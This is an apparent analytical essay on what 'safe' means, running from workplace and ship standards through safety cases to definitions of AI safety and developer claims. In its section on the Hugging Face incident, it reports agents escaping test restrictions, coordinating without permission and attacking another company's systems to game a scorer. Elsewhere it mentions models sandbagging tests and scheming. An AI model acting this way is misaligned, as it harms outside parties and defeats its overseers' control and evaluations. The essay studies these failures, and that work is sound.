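OSHA brought back the limit of one part per million in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk. It calculated that over a working lifetime the old limit would lead to about 95 extra deaths from leukaemia per 1,000 workers, and the new one to about 10. So a workplace that only just meets the standard carries roughly ten times the risk that Stevens had used as his example of a significant one. OSHA stopped there because it didn't think industry could feasibly go lower, so a worker who hears that the air "meets the standard" would be wrong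 to conclude that the remaining risk is trivial.

### The rod without its standard

Benzene at one part per million was just as dangerous between 1980 and 1987, when the limit had no legal force, as it was afterwards. The two identical cars in the LessWrong thread were equally safe, although a standard existed for only one of their rods. That seems right about rods that already exist, but abolishing a standard could make next year's rods less safe if manufacturers start using cheaper steel.

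The commenter who imagined the cars also raised a problem with defining "safe" as "meets the standard". Meeting the standard proves safety only if the standard is reasonable, and "reasonable" needs a definition too. Whoever writes that definition must either rely on ordinary, informal judgement at some point or define everything. The commenter hadn't given up on defining everything, but admitted that nobody has done it yet.

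This regress shows that a document cannot replace judgement altogether, but it is a much weaker objection to writing standards. A carpenter who checks a shelf with a spirit level is trusting that the maker tested the level, and he is still better off than a carpenter who judges by eye. Relying on a standard becomes a problem when people stop asking whether the standard is any good.

### The Titanic's lifeboats

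The *Titanic* is the usual example of a ship that met a bad standard, and figures from the official British inquiry of 1912 support this. British rules set the number of lifeboats by the ship's size, with a top category of 10,000 tons and above. Ships in that category had to carry 16 boats and some extra capacity, enough in total for fewer than 1,000 people. The *Titanic* carried 20 boats with room for 1,178.

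So its owners had done more than the law required. But about 2,200 people were on board when it sank, and the lifeboats could hold only a little over half of them. When full, the ship would have carried about 3,500 people, and the boats could have held a third of them.

The lifeboat scale dated from 1894, when the largest liners were about 13,000 tons. Officials had not changed its top category by the time the *Titanic* was built at more than 46,000 tons. The rules also allowed a ship to carry less of the extra lifeboat capacity if watertight compartments divided its hull well enough.

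In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) blames the Titanic's shortage of lifeboats on the belief that the ship was unsinkable. Given the rules, the owners may simply have provided the number required. The two explanations are compatible, since people who trust the hull have little reason to question the number of boats.

Without any better standard, a passenger who knew the two figures could have subtracted one from the other and found that about 1,000 people had no place in a boat. This is the sort of informal judgement that the commenter said every standard depends on.

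More boats alone would not have been enough. Only about 700 people survived, so well over 400 places went unused, partly because the crew lowered boats half empty. A rule requiring a seat for everyone would have fixed the most obvious problem but not others, such as the lack of proper drills.

### When the calculation may be wrong

To avoid such mistakes, a regulator might replace rules about boats and tons with a limit on the probability of death. That limit would apply to the right quantity, but someone has to estimate the probability, and some estimates deserve more trust than others.

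Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that the concept of safety has to include the probability of harm, its severity, and uncertainty about the estimate. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of collapse at 1 in 100,000 for each of two bridges. The first is a common design with thousands of copies and a century of records. The second uses a new material that has been tested for six months. Most people would still rather drive over the first bridge, and it seems natural to call it safer.

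Hansson tests the idea by imagining a builder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An analysis confirms that the probability of sinking is extremely low. At that probability, lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life they could be expected to save. The money would do far more good elsewhere, so the analyst recommends leaving out the lifeboats. Hansson thinks a good engineer should refuse, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could be disastrous.

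Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the arithmetic behind this kind of worry in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Applied to the ship, it looks like this:

P(sinks) = P(sinks | analysis sound) × P(analysis sound) + P(sinks | analysis flawed) × P(analysis flawed).

Suppose the analysis gives a chance of one in a billion, but one such analysis in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and a ship with a flawed analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. These figures are invented but not extreme. The second term, the chance that the analysis is flawed and the ship sinks, is then 1 in 100,000, about 10,000 times the reported probability. At that risk, the lifeboats cost about 100,000 dollars per life saved, which is a bargain.

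With these numbers, a more careful cost-benefit analysis would also recommend the boats. Hansson doubts whether anyone could supply the numbers. He finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility of its own error. Even for ordinary materials, he points out, engineers often have too little data to choose between two mathematical curves that match for typical strength but differ widely for the rare weak specimen. People's behaviour is even harder to predict. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

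Engineers deal with this by leaving room for error. They may design a bridge to bear twice the heaviest load they expect. Hansson lists five things such a safety factor protects against: heavier loads than expected, worse materials, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Engineers can sometimes put probabilities on the first two, but hardly ever on the rest. They also use several independent barriers. Sweden's plan for nuclear waste puts it in copper canisters, surrounds these with clay and buries everything deep in rock, so that if the copper fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay and the rock remain as barriers.

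Hansson's advice needs a limit, because some uncertainty always remains and an anxious engineer could use it to demand a second set of lifeboats. Extra barriers can also do harm. In 1915 the steamer *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. Its owners had added lifeboats and rafts a few weeks earlier, as ships everywhere took on more boats after the *Titanic*. The historian George Hilton argued that these additions helped make an already unstable ship less stable.

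Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, answered Möller, Hansson and Peterson in *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk* (2009). He agreed that uncertainty matters, but thought it belonged in the concept of risk. He defined risk as what might happen, what the consequences would be and how uncertain people are about both, rather than as probability combined with severity. On that definition, the untried bridge carries more risk than the familiar one, and people can again call a thing safe when its risk is low enough.

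Much of this dispute is about which word should express the uncertainty, and both sides would give the same advice to a driver at the untried bridge. They also agree that a criterion of the form "the estimated probability must be below t" is incomplete unless it also specifies how good the estimate must be.

### Who decides how much is too much?

Even if the estimates were perfect, somebody would still have to choose the threshold, and experts on steel or benzene have no special authority over that choice. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that 1 in 1,000 is about the highest yearly chance of death that most workers should have to tolerate, while the limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000. A worker's death is as bad as a passer-by's, but the limits differ because of a view about fairness, since the worker gets paid and has at least some choice about the job.

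The choice of harms involves judgements of the same kind. In Hansson's example, people expect a bridge's designer to make sure that it won't collapse, but they have not traditionally held her responsible for those who jump from it or throw things at the boats below. Stress tests on the steel won't settle whether they should. One could argue that they should because she can put up a barrier far more easily than anyone can later, or that they shouldn't because no designer can foresee every misuse.

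Below the upper limit, British regulators require a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. ALARP gives companies a reason to do better than a fixed limit would require, but deciding what is "grossly" disproportionate or "reasonably" practicable takes a lot of judgement.

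A criterion that multiplies probability by severity runs into trouble with the worst harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that if an AI model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a model with a 1 in 10 chance and one with a 1 in 10 billion chance would be equally bad. The paper suggests avoiding this problem with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite improvement, so a company that treated the severity as infinite could never stop reducing the risk. It would have to treat the harm as enormous but finite, or set a maximum probability for it directly.

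In a recent argument about OpenAI, two people chose different thresholds for a lesser harm, and they could have done so even if they agreed on every fact about OpenAI's computers. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Sean Heelan, who complained that OpenAI treats its training runs as if they must go ahead and promises only to minimise incidents. Heelan thought the company should have to guarantee that its models won't interfere with anybody else's systems, and that if it can't, that is its own problem. Mowshowitz could accept some interference if OpenAI was able to pay for the damage and did pay, but not if the damage might be unlimited.

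### What a standard is still good for

One of Manheim's critics on LessWrong argued that standards for AI are impossible, and also unnecessary because engineers in other fields have had standards and drifted into failure anyway. Manheim answered that those failures show only that standards are insufficient. His logic was right, since lifejackets aren't unnecessary just because some people drown while wearing them.

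The main benefit of a standard is that outsiders can check whether it has been met. If a rule requires a certain number of lifeboats, a passenger can count them instead of having to trust the shipowner's word that the ship is safe. Similarly, a car buyer can look up a crash-test result without knowing anything about seatbelts.

A written standard also makes failures easier to see, including flaws in the standard itself. After the *Titanic* sank, the inquiry could compare the rule with the number of boats and passengers, and show where the rule had gone wrong. Governments agreed in 1914 that ships must have a lifeboat place for everyone on board. If the law had required only "adequate" boats, the owners could have argued for years that theirs had been adequate for any accident a sensible person would have expected.

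A written criterion also helps people assign blame. A ship owner who carries too few lifeboats has broken the rule, while one who complies with a foolish rule can blame the officials who wrote it. This works less well for the victims, because a company can defend itself by citing a standard it knows is out of date. White Star, the *Titanic*'s owner, could truthfully say that it had exceeded the lifeboat requirements.

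### An argument instead of a checklist

Some industries deal with outdated rules by asking the company to argue that its own system is safe, in what is called a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Britain has also required them for offshore oil and gas installations under regulations made in 1992, which followed the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea that killed 167 people.

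In a safety case, a company has to state its claim along with the use and setting it covers, give evidence, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. A crane's manufacturer, for example, might claim that the crane can lift loads of up to five tonnes on a building site, with a trained operator, in winds below a stated speed. Claiming only that the crane is safe would not be enough, because a reader wouldn't know what would count against the claim.

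The explanation is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. As with ARC's tests of GPT-4, the strength of the evidence depends on how good a chance the testers had of finding the danger. They may have had too little time, or the model may have detected the test and underperformed. A company has to address these possibilities in its argument, which critics can then challenge.

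Their own example begins with the claim that a frontier system (one of the most capable AI models) does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim by hazard and use two as illustrations, the model deceiving its developers about its aims and the model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, they ask what the developer did while building the model, when releasing it and after its release.

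The last step matters to them because they think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. They argue that much of the AI literature treats a model as safe to release because tests at the end found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, attribute a plane's safety to decisions its designers made from the start, and treat test flights as only one part of the evidence. The criticism seems fair, though aircraft designers have the advantage of knowing why a wing holds. AI developers often can't say which decision in training produced a given behaviour.

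A safety case also needs an honest author. Engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it merely confirms what the company wanted to hear. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had recently been given a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. They had a structured argument and a lot of evidence, but they missed the hazard that probably destroyed the plane.

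So a safety case still rests on informal judgement, as every standard does. Somebody has to decide whether the argument is good enough and whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers should all help decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. They cite work by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research that cut a measured rate of scheming, or covert misbehaviour by a model, from over 10% to under 1%. The figures show that the technique helped, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the people it could hurt may judge that differently from the company.

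### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI proposed in a post of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

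Safety matters during training because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests that July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company. Feakins and colleagues had criticized safety cases that start at release, but this one would end before release.

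The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work. A team first argues that its training run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Somebody else then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect. Auditors must get enough access to check whether the argument holds.

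The dissenting report is a sensible guard against safety that exists only on paper. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case could have used a colleague whose job was to assume that the plane was dangerous. But the dissenter is still a colleague, and the leaders who hold the veto work for the company that wants the model.

Mowshowitz called the proposal a good list to aim for, and far ahead of current practice if OpenAI really carried it out, but he did not think that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about the habit of listing risks one by one, which runs into Waismann's problem of gaps that nobody can foresee. He also wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. A failed escape would then be recorded as a warning rather than as a success for the safeguards.

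By November the company said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages, from research through internal use to public release, and says a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. These stages cover more of a model's life than the September guidelines did.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations will also examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, and that one of them, METR, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September.

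OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set level of capability. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and leaves open who would enforce the limits.

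Perplexity is an attractive criterion because it is exact, but it measures how well a model predicts, not what harm it might do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom adds that the scores OpenAI has published come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside can verify them.

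## What do people mean when they call an AI system safe?

A developer who wanted to limit harm directly, instead of limiting perplexity, would first have to decide which harms count. People who write about AI safety disagree about that. Some count every kind of harm that AI causes, while others count only mass death and comparable losses.

### One chatbot, several verdicts

Some writers start from engineers' definition of safety. Ibrahim Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Like the definition in Guide 51, this doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Habli says that anyone who sets that limit has to ask who would find the risk unacceptable and what they would get in return for bearing it. A surgeon's cut is a harm, for example, but patients accept it because they expect to benefit. He counts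 discrimination and threats to democratic institutions as harms, along with injuries.

Habli also argues that safety depends on context. A program that reads scans may be safe where a doctor checks every result, but unsafe in a hospital that bought it to make up for a shortage of doctors. This makes his definition hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots. He complains that developers often deliberately avoid saying what these chatbots are for. Companies that build products on them usually can't inspect the model or its training data well enough to estimate how likely it is to hurt anyone.

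Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give a broader definition, but of a field of research rather than a safe system. On their view, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. They reject the idea that the field is only about catastrophes, and they want funders and governments to take work on bias and privacy just as seriously. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of engineering. That idea would exclude philosophical work on whether advanced AI might seek power, and legal proposals such as licences for large models, because neither uses engineers' methods.

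Under their account, all harms matter to the field, but that isn't enough to determine whether a system is safe. Someone who halves the number of people a chatbot misleads has done safety research, even if the chatbot still misleads far too many.

Two American policy documents differ widely in what they mean by "safe". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. The Blueprint puts safety under its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", and treats discrimination and bias as safety problems for independent auditors to look for. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was mainly meant to prevent mass casualties and enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could meet either document's standard of safety and fail the other's.

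Suppose a city's housing office runs a chatbot that advises people applying for flats. It is too limited to help anyone make a weapon or attack a power station, but it steers applicants with foreign-sounding names towards worse buildings, and nobody at the office has noticed. This chatbot is safe in SB 1047's sense but unsafe in the Blueprint's. Habli would probably also call it unsafe, since few applicants would accept such treatment if asked. An engineer who counts only injury, pollution and damage to property would call it safe unless a tenant was injured because of the poor conditions in one of the worse buildings.

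Now the office switches to a chatbot built on a much more capable model. The new chatbot treats all applicants alike, so it could pass an audit for discrimination. But a user who persists can also get it to give expert help with a biological weapon, which makes it the kind of model that worried the supporters of SB 1047.

An official and a legislator could disagree about whether either chatbot is safe even if they agreed on all the facts and on the threshold for every harm they both count. They differ over which harms to count, and they could find this out quickly by asking each other which harms they mean when they say "safe".

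### Has the word widened?

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, think that "safe" now covers more than it used to. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words connected with harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to milder behaviour, such as a single unintended act, which Haslam called **vertical creep**, and to different kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague at work, which he called **horizontal creep**.

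To show that the meaning of "safe" has gradually widened, Fearnley and Habli start from its definition in safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. In that field, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mostly means physical harm, but includes severe psychological damage such as trauma. They chose this definition because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of safety science, industrial standards for electronics and cars already use it, and people in the field broadly agree on it.

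Compared with this baseline, they find horizontal creep in two directions. One is towards injustice. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, listed influence on democracy and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The other is towards existential risks from AI systems that nobody has built yet. They find vertical creep in the growing attention to users' moods, loneliness and dependence on chatbots. They think this is partly due to concern for vulnerable people. For example, a companion chatbot that most adults would find mildly annoying might do real damage to a lonely 14-year-old.

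The case for vertical creep is fairly convincing. It is less clear that existential risk is a new kind of harm, because human extinction involves death, which is already a central harm in safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes people losing control over their own future without dying, which does go beyond the baseline.

The direction of the creep also depends on the starting point. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that people have defined AI safety in terms of catastrophe for as long as the phrase "AI safety" has existed. From that starting point, the term originally referred to dangers such as extinction and only later came to include problems such as biased hiring software. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, not only earlier uses with later ones.

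They don't claim that the wider meaning of "safe" is good or bad overall. They see two benefits: companies look for more kinds of harm and may notice how these combine, and safety cases have to be more specific. A company that once wrote "safe" and meant "won't injure anyone" now has to explain whether its product might also discriminate or make people dependent on it, but only because readers can no longer guess what the company means.

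People's different uses of "safe" have led to quarrels, including among researchers. After the first international AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, also being responsible for preventing discrimination. Some researchers who work on making AI reliable don't want to be associated with movements concerned about extinction.

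A broad meaning of "safe" can also make it easier to pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. If a "safety" test includes questions of fact, a developer can raise its score just by building a more knowledgeable model, which might be more dangerous in other ways. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes useless in practice. But they also think the old engineering definition would miss many of the harms AI does.

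### What a loose word is good for

Wang is less worried about the lack of a shared definition. He describes AI safety as a boundary object, a sociological term for something that lets different groups work together even though each understands it differently. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights, disruption to jobs and biological weapons. An official who worried about biased benefits software and another who worried about engineered viruses could both support it without first agreeing on a definition of "safe".

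The same looseness lets people attach other aims to the word. Wang notes that American limits on exports of advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but supporters can present them as AI safety measures. He also quotes Kamala Harris, then vice president, who asked at the 2023 summit about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake pictures: "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes Harris to be asking whose safety the summit was about. A definition fixed too early would have settled that question without her, probably in favour of the people who took part in choosing it.

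People with different ideas of safety can work together until somebody has to choose between those ideas. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who had worked on those subjects as part of "safety" then learned that the government was willing to leave them out. Similarly, two officials who define safety differently can set up an inspectorate together, but they have to decide whether discrimination counts as a safety problem before they can jointly certify a housing chatbot.

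### Is a model safe, or only a use of it?

Even people who agree on the harms may disagree about what "safe" describes. In ordinary speech, whether something is safe depends on how it is used as well as on the thing itself. Several writers think that the safety of an AI system depends almost entirely on how it is used.

The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2025) compares AI to a laptop in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*. He argues that people can use a laptop well or badly, but the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and that the same is true of AI. He therefore prefers to talk about "responsible AI". He allows that some other products can be unsafe in themselves, such as an aeroplane with a large chance of a mishap even when its pilot is attentive and skilled.

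The laptop is a poor example, because laptops can be unsafe in just this way. In 2006 Dell recalled about four million laptop batteries that could overheat and catch fire however responsibly people used the laptops. Ng also compares AI as a whole with laptops, but the exception he makes is for individual aeroplanes. Even if flight as a technology is neither safe nor unsafe, a particular aircraft can be unsafe, and perhaps a particular AI model can be too.

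Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, make a stronger case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for an email telling an employee that a deadline is near and she should click a link. Managers send such emails every day. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model. To stop the model from writing the criminal's email, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the best defences are outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail.

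They make exceptions for a few things, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further when they say that people have to specify a context before they can "even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". This is close to Manheim's original claim about standards, and it is too strong for the same reason. A context can be very broad. People ask whether a drug is safe for adults, without naming an adult or an illness, and a similar question makes sense for a model:

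x is safe across a set of uses S if, for every use U in S and every relevant harm h, P(h | x, U) ≤ t(h).

Much of the dispute is about which uses belong in S. If S includes everything a criminal might try, every capable chatbot is unsafe. As Narayanan and Kapoor remark, testers who ask whether a model can be misused will always find that it can. Regulators certify an aeroplane on how it behaves with ordinary pilots, including tired ones, even though a hijacker could crash it. If S covers normal and mildly careless use, a model can pass or fail, and the result depends partly on how its developer built it.

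In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to take safety measures at the level of the model, and sometimes at the level of the system or the setting where people use it. This is sensible, but where to take safety measures is a slightly different question from whether safety is a property of the model. For example, a town can reduce drownings by teaching children to swim, even though drowning isn't a property of children.

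*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system for a particular use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads and at particular speeds. "Upstream" safety covers questions that come up before anyone has chosen a use, such as whether a model can evade human control. An upstream question still involves a setting, even if it is only a test on the developer's own computers.

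### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, such a test caused harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the models as agents, copies that carry out long tasks by themselves, and had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. Some agents bypassed the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI under control. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could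 cheat. Many joined even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they say these tools are often unreliable. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

That report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives good evidence for the view that safety depends on how a model is used. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it puts on its public products. When it later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure, it found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. If the rate under the original conditions were one run in 50 (an invented figure), a hundredfold drop would make it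 one in 5,000. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the same model would be unsafe in the test but within the threshold in ChatGPT.

But the models also contributed to the incident. One internal research model drove most of the attack. During a training run that contributed to this model, agents had become more likely to cheat by probing the systems around them, and the training had reinforced this behavior. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A neutral tool doesn't attack other systems without direction, so it is hard to describe the incident as merely the irresponsible use of one.

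The incident doesn't quite match Ng's unsafe aeroplane either, because his pilot is attentive. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp its significance. The incident also falls outside Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument. OpenAI names cheating on tasks, known as **reward hacking**, as a primary driver of the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor had listed it among the failures to which their argument applies less strongly.

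Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to the way people talked about the incident, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilisation and their attack as a conspiracy. Olson thinks such language distracts from the human failures at OpenAI, and that the real danger lies in inadequate safeguards. She is right that a company can't pass the blame to its software, but blaming the company doesn't make the model safe. The model can also be unsafe whether or not the agents "wanted" anything.

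Whether the incident shows that the system was unsafe again depends on which harms count. Under SB 1047's sense of the word, it doesn't, since nobody died and neither report describes damage on the scale the bill addressed. At most, it would be a warning of what such agents might do elsewhere. In Habli's sense, the system was unsafe in that test, because the agents took over another company's servers and obtained some private data, and Hugging Face had never agreed to the risk.

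### Critics who leave the word open

People outside AI companies also use "safe" without saying what it covers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a short Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers.

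The statement does not define "safely" or "controllably". Critics objected that nobody would know when its conditions had been met, so a temporary ban could easily become permanent. They also asked how scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one.

Some signatories explained their position in comments published with the statement, though they weren't directly answering these objections. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was not calling for a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Russell makes clear which harm he has in mind, but "adequate" doesn't specify a threshold any more than "safely" did.

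Bengio was more definite, and wanted scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through the systems' own faulty aims or through malicious use. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because it would disqualify almost any general-purpose AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, a system that can write an email about a deadline for a manager can also write one for a criminal.

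A better defence is that the statement leaves the definition of "safe" to scientists, much as American food law does for additives. But the food rules also require those scientists to consider an additive's intended use and to leave a wide safety margin, while the statement contains no such guidance for its future experts.

The signatories can reasonably say that they don't have to define "safe" as fully as a company does, because they aren't claiming that anything is safe. The fear of extinction explains why they want a ban, but it isn't enough to decide when to lift one. A superintelligence that killed no one might still take away people's control over their future, and some chance of disaster would always remain. To decide when to lift a ban, the signatories would have to list the harms that the scientific consensus must cover and set the highest acceptable probability for each.

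## When does a developer's safety claim say nothing?

Unlike the people who signed the superintelligence statement, developers claim on launch pages and in long technical reports that their own products are safe, or safer than before. Before deciding whether to believe such a claim, a reader has to work out whether it means anything.

### Meaningless, false and empty

An **empty claim** is one that rules out no outcome its audience could realistically check, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. An example is a company's announcement that safety is at the heart of everything it builds. People understand the announcement, and it may well be true, but nothing they could find out about the company's chatbot would conflict with it. Empty claims are different from meaningless claims and false ones. If the company announced that its chatbot was "qwrgz", the claim would be meaningless,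 because nobody knows what would make it true. If it announced that the chatbot had never given anyone a recipe for nerve gas, when in fact it had, the claim would be false.

Critics who call such claims meaningless give the company an easy reply, since everybody does know what "safe" means. The company would find it harder to explain what a customer should expect to see if the claim were wrong.

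Whether a claim is empty also depends on who hears it. An employee who can look up the results of an internal test can check a claim about them, but a customer can only trust the company. How far the customer should trust it depends on what the company would have said about a worse product. The claim is evidence of safety only if

P(company makes the claim | system is safe) > P(company makes the claim | system is unsafe).

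Suppose 95 out of 100 companies with safe chatbots call them safe, and so do 95 out of 100 with unsafe ones. A customer who hears one of these companies call its chatbot safe learns nothing about whether it is. This is a different problem from the one that worried Ayer. A used-car dealer's "the brakes are fine" is a factual statement that a mechanic could refute, but a buyer learns little from it if the dealer says it about every car.

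### Five questions for the company

When people talk about beaches and shovels, context tells them which harms, which use and how much risk the speaker has in mind. Readers have too little experience of a new AI system to fill in these details, so the company has to. It also has to show that it is entitled to its claim. That gives five questions:

1. Which harms does the claim cover?
2. In what use of the system?
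3. Compared with what, or below what threshold?
4. On what evidence?
5. What finding would make the company withdraw it?

A claim can be informative without answering all five questions. "This model refuses to help with weapons more often than last year's" contains no threshold, but it would be wrong if the new model refused less often. The question about withdrawal is the hardest to leave unanswered, because even if the company presents a lot of data, its claim is empty if it can't think of any finding that would make it withdraw the claim.

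In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model takes on whatever role its user gives it, so developers should meet a higher bar for more powerful models, even those released only for trivial jobs. By this reasoning, a drone built for family photos that can carry heavy loads should get the same scrutiny as a military drone. This makes sense for misuse, since a developer can't choose what criminals do. It makes less sense for the housing chatbot that steered applicants to worse buildings, because that harm came from the chatbot's job and had little to do with its power.

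### GPT-4, in a slogan and in numbers

On LessWrong, benwr cited Sam Altman calling GPT-4 the "safest model yet" as an example of a nearly meaningless statement. That wording seems to be benwr's paraphrase. In his launch thread, preserved on Thread Reader, Altman called GPT-4 "our most capable and aligned model yet" and added that it was "still flawed, still limited". "Aligned" means roughly that a model does what its developers intend, which isn't quite the same as safe.

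On its product page, however, OpenAI introduces GPT-4 as "producing safer and more useful responses". Readers can't answer any of the five questions from this slogan alone, or tell what the responses are safer than.

Further down the same page, OpenAI makes a much better claim. On its internal evaluations, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, an earlier model, to respond to requests for disallowed content. The claim includes a comparison and a kind of evidence, and it covers only the harms in OpenAI's content rules. An outsider could test it by giving both models the same forbidden requests. If GPT-4 answered as many as GPT-3.5 did, that would count against the claim.

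However, the page doesn't give the starting rate. GPT-4 would answer nine out of 100 forbidden requests if GPT-3.5 answered 50, but about one if GPT-3.5 answered five. A customer might accept the second rate but not the first.

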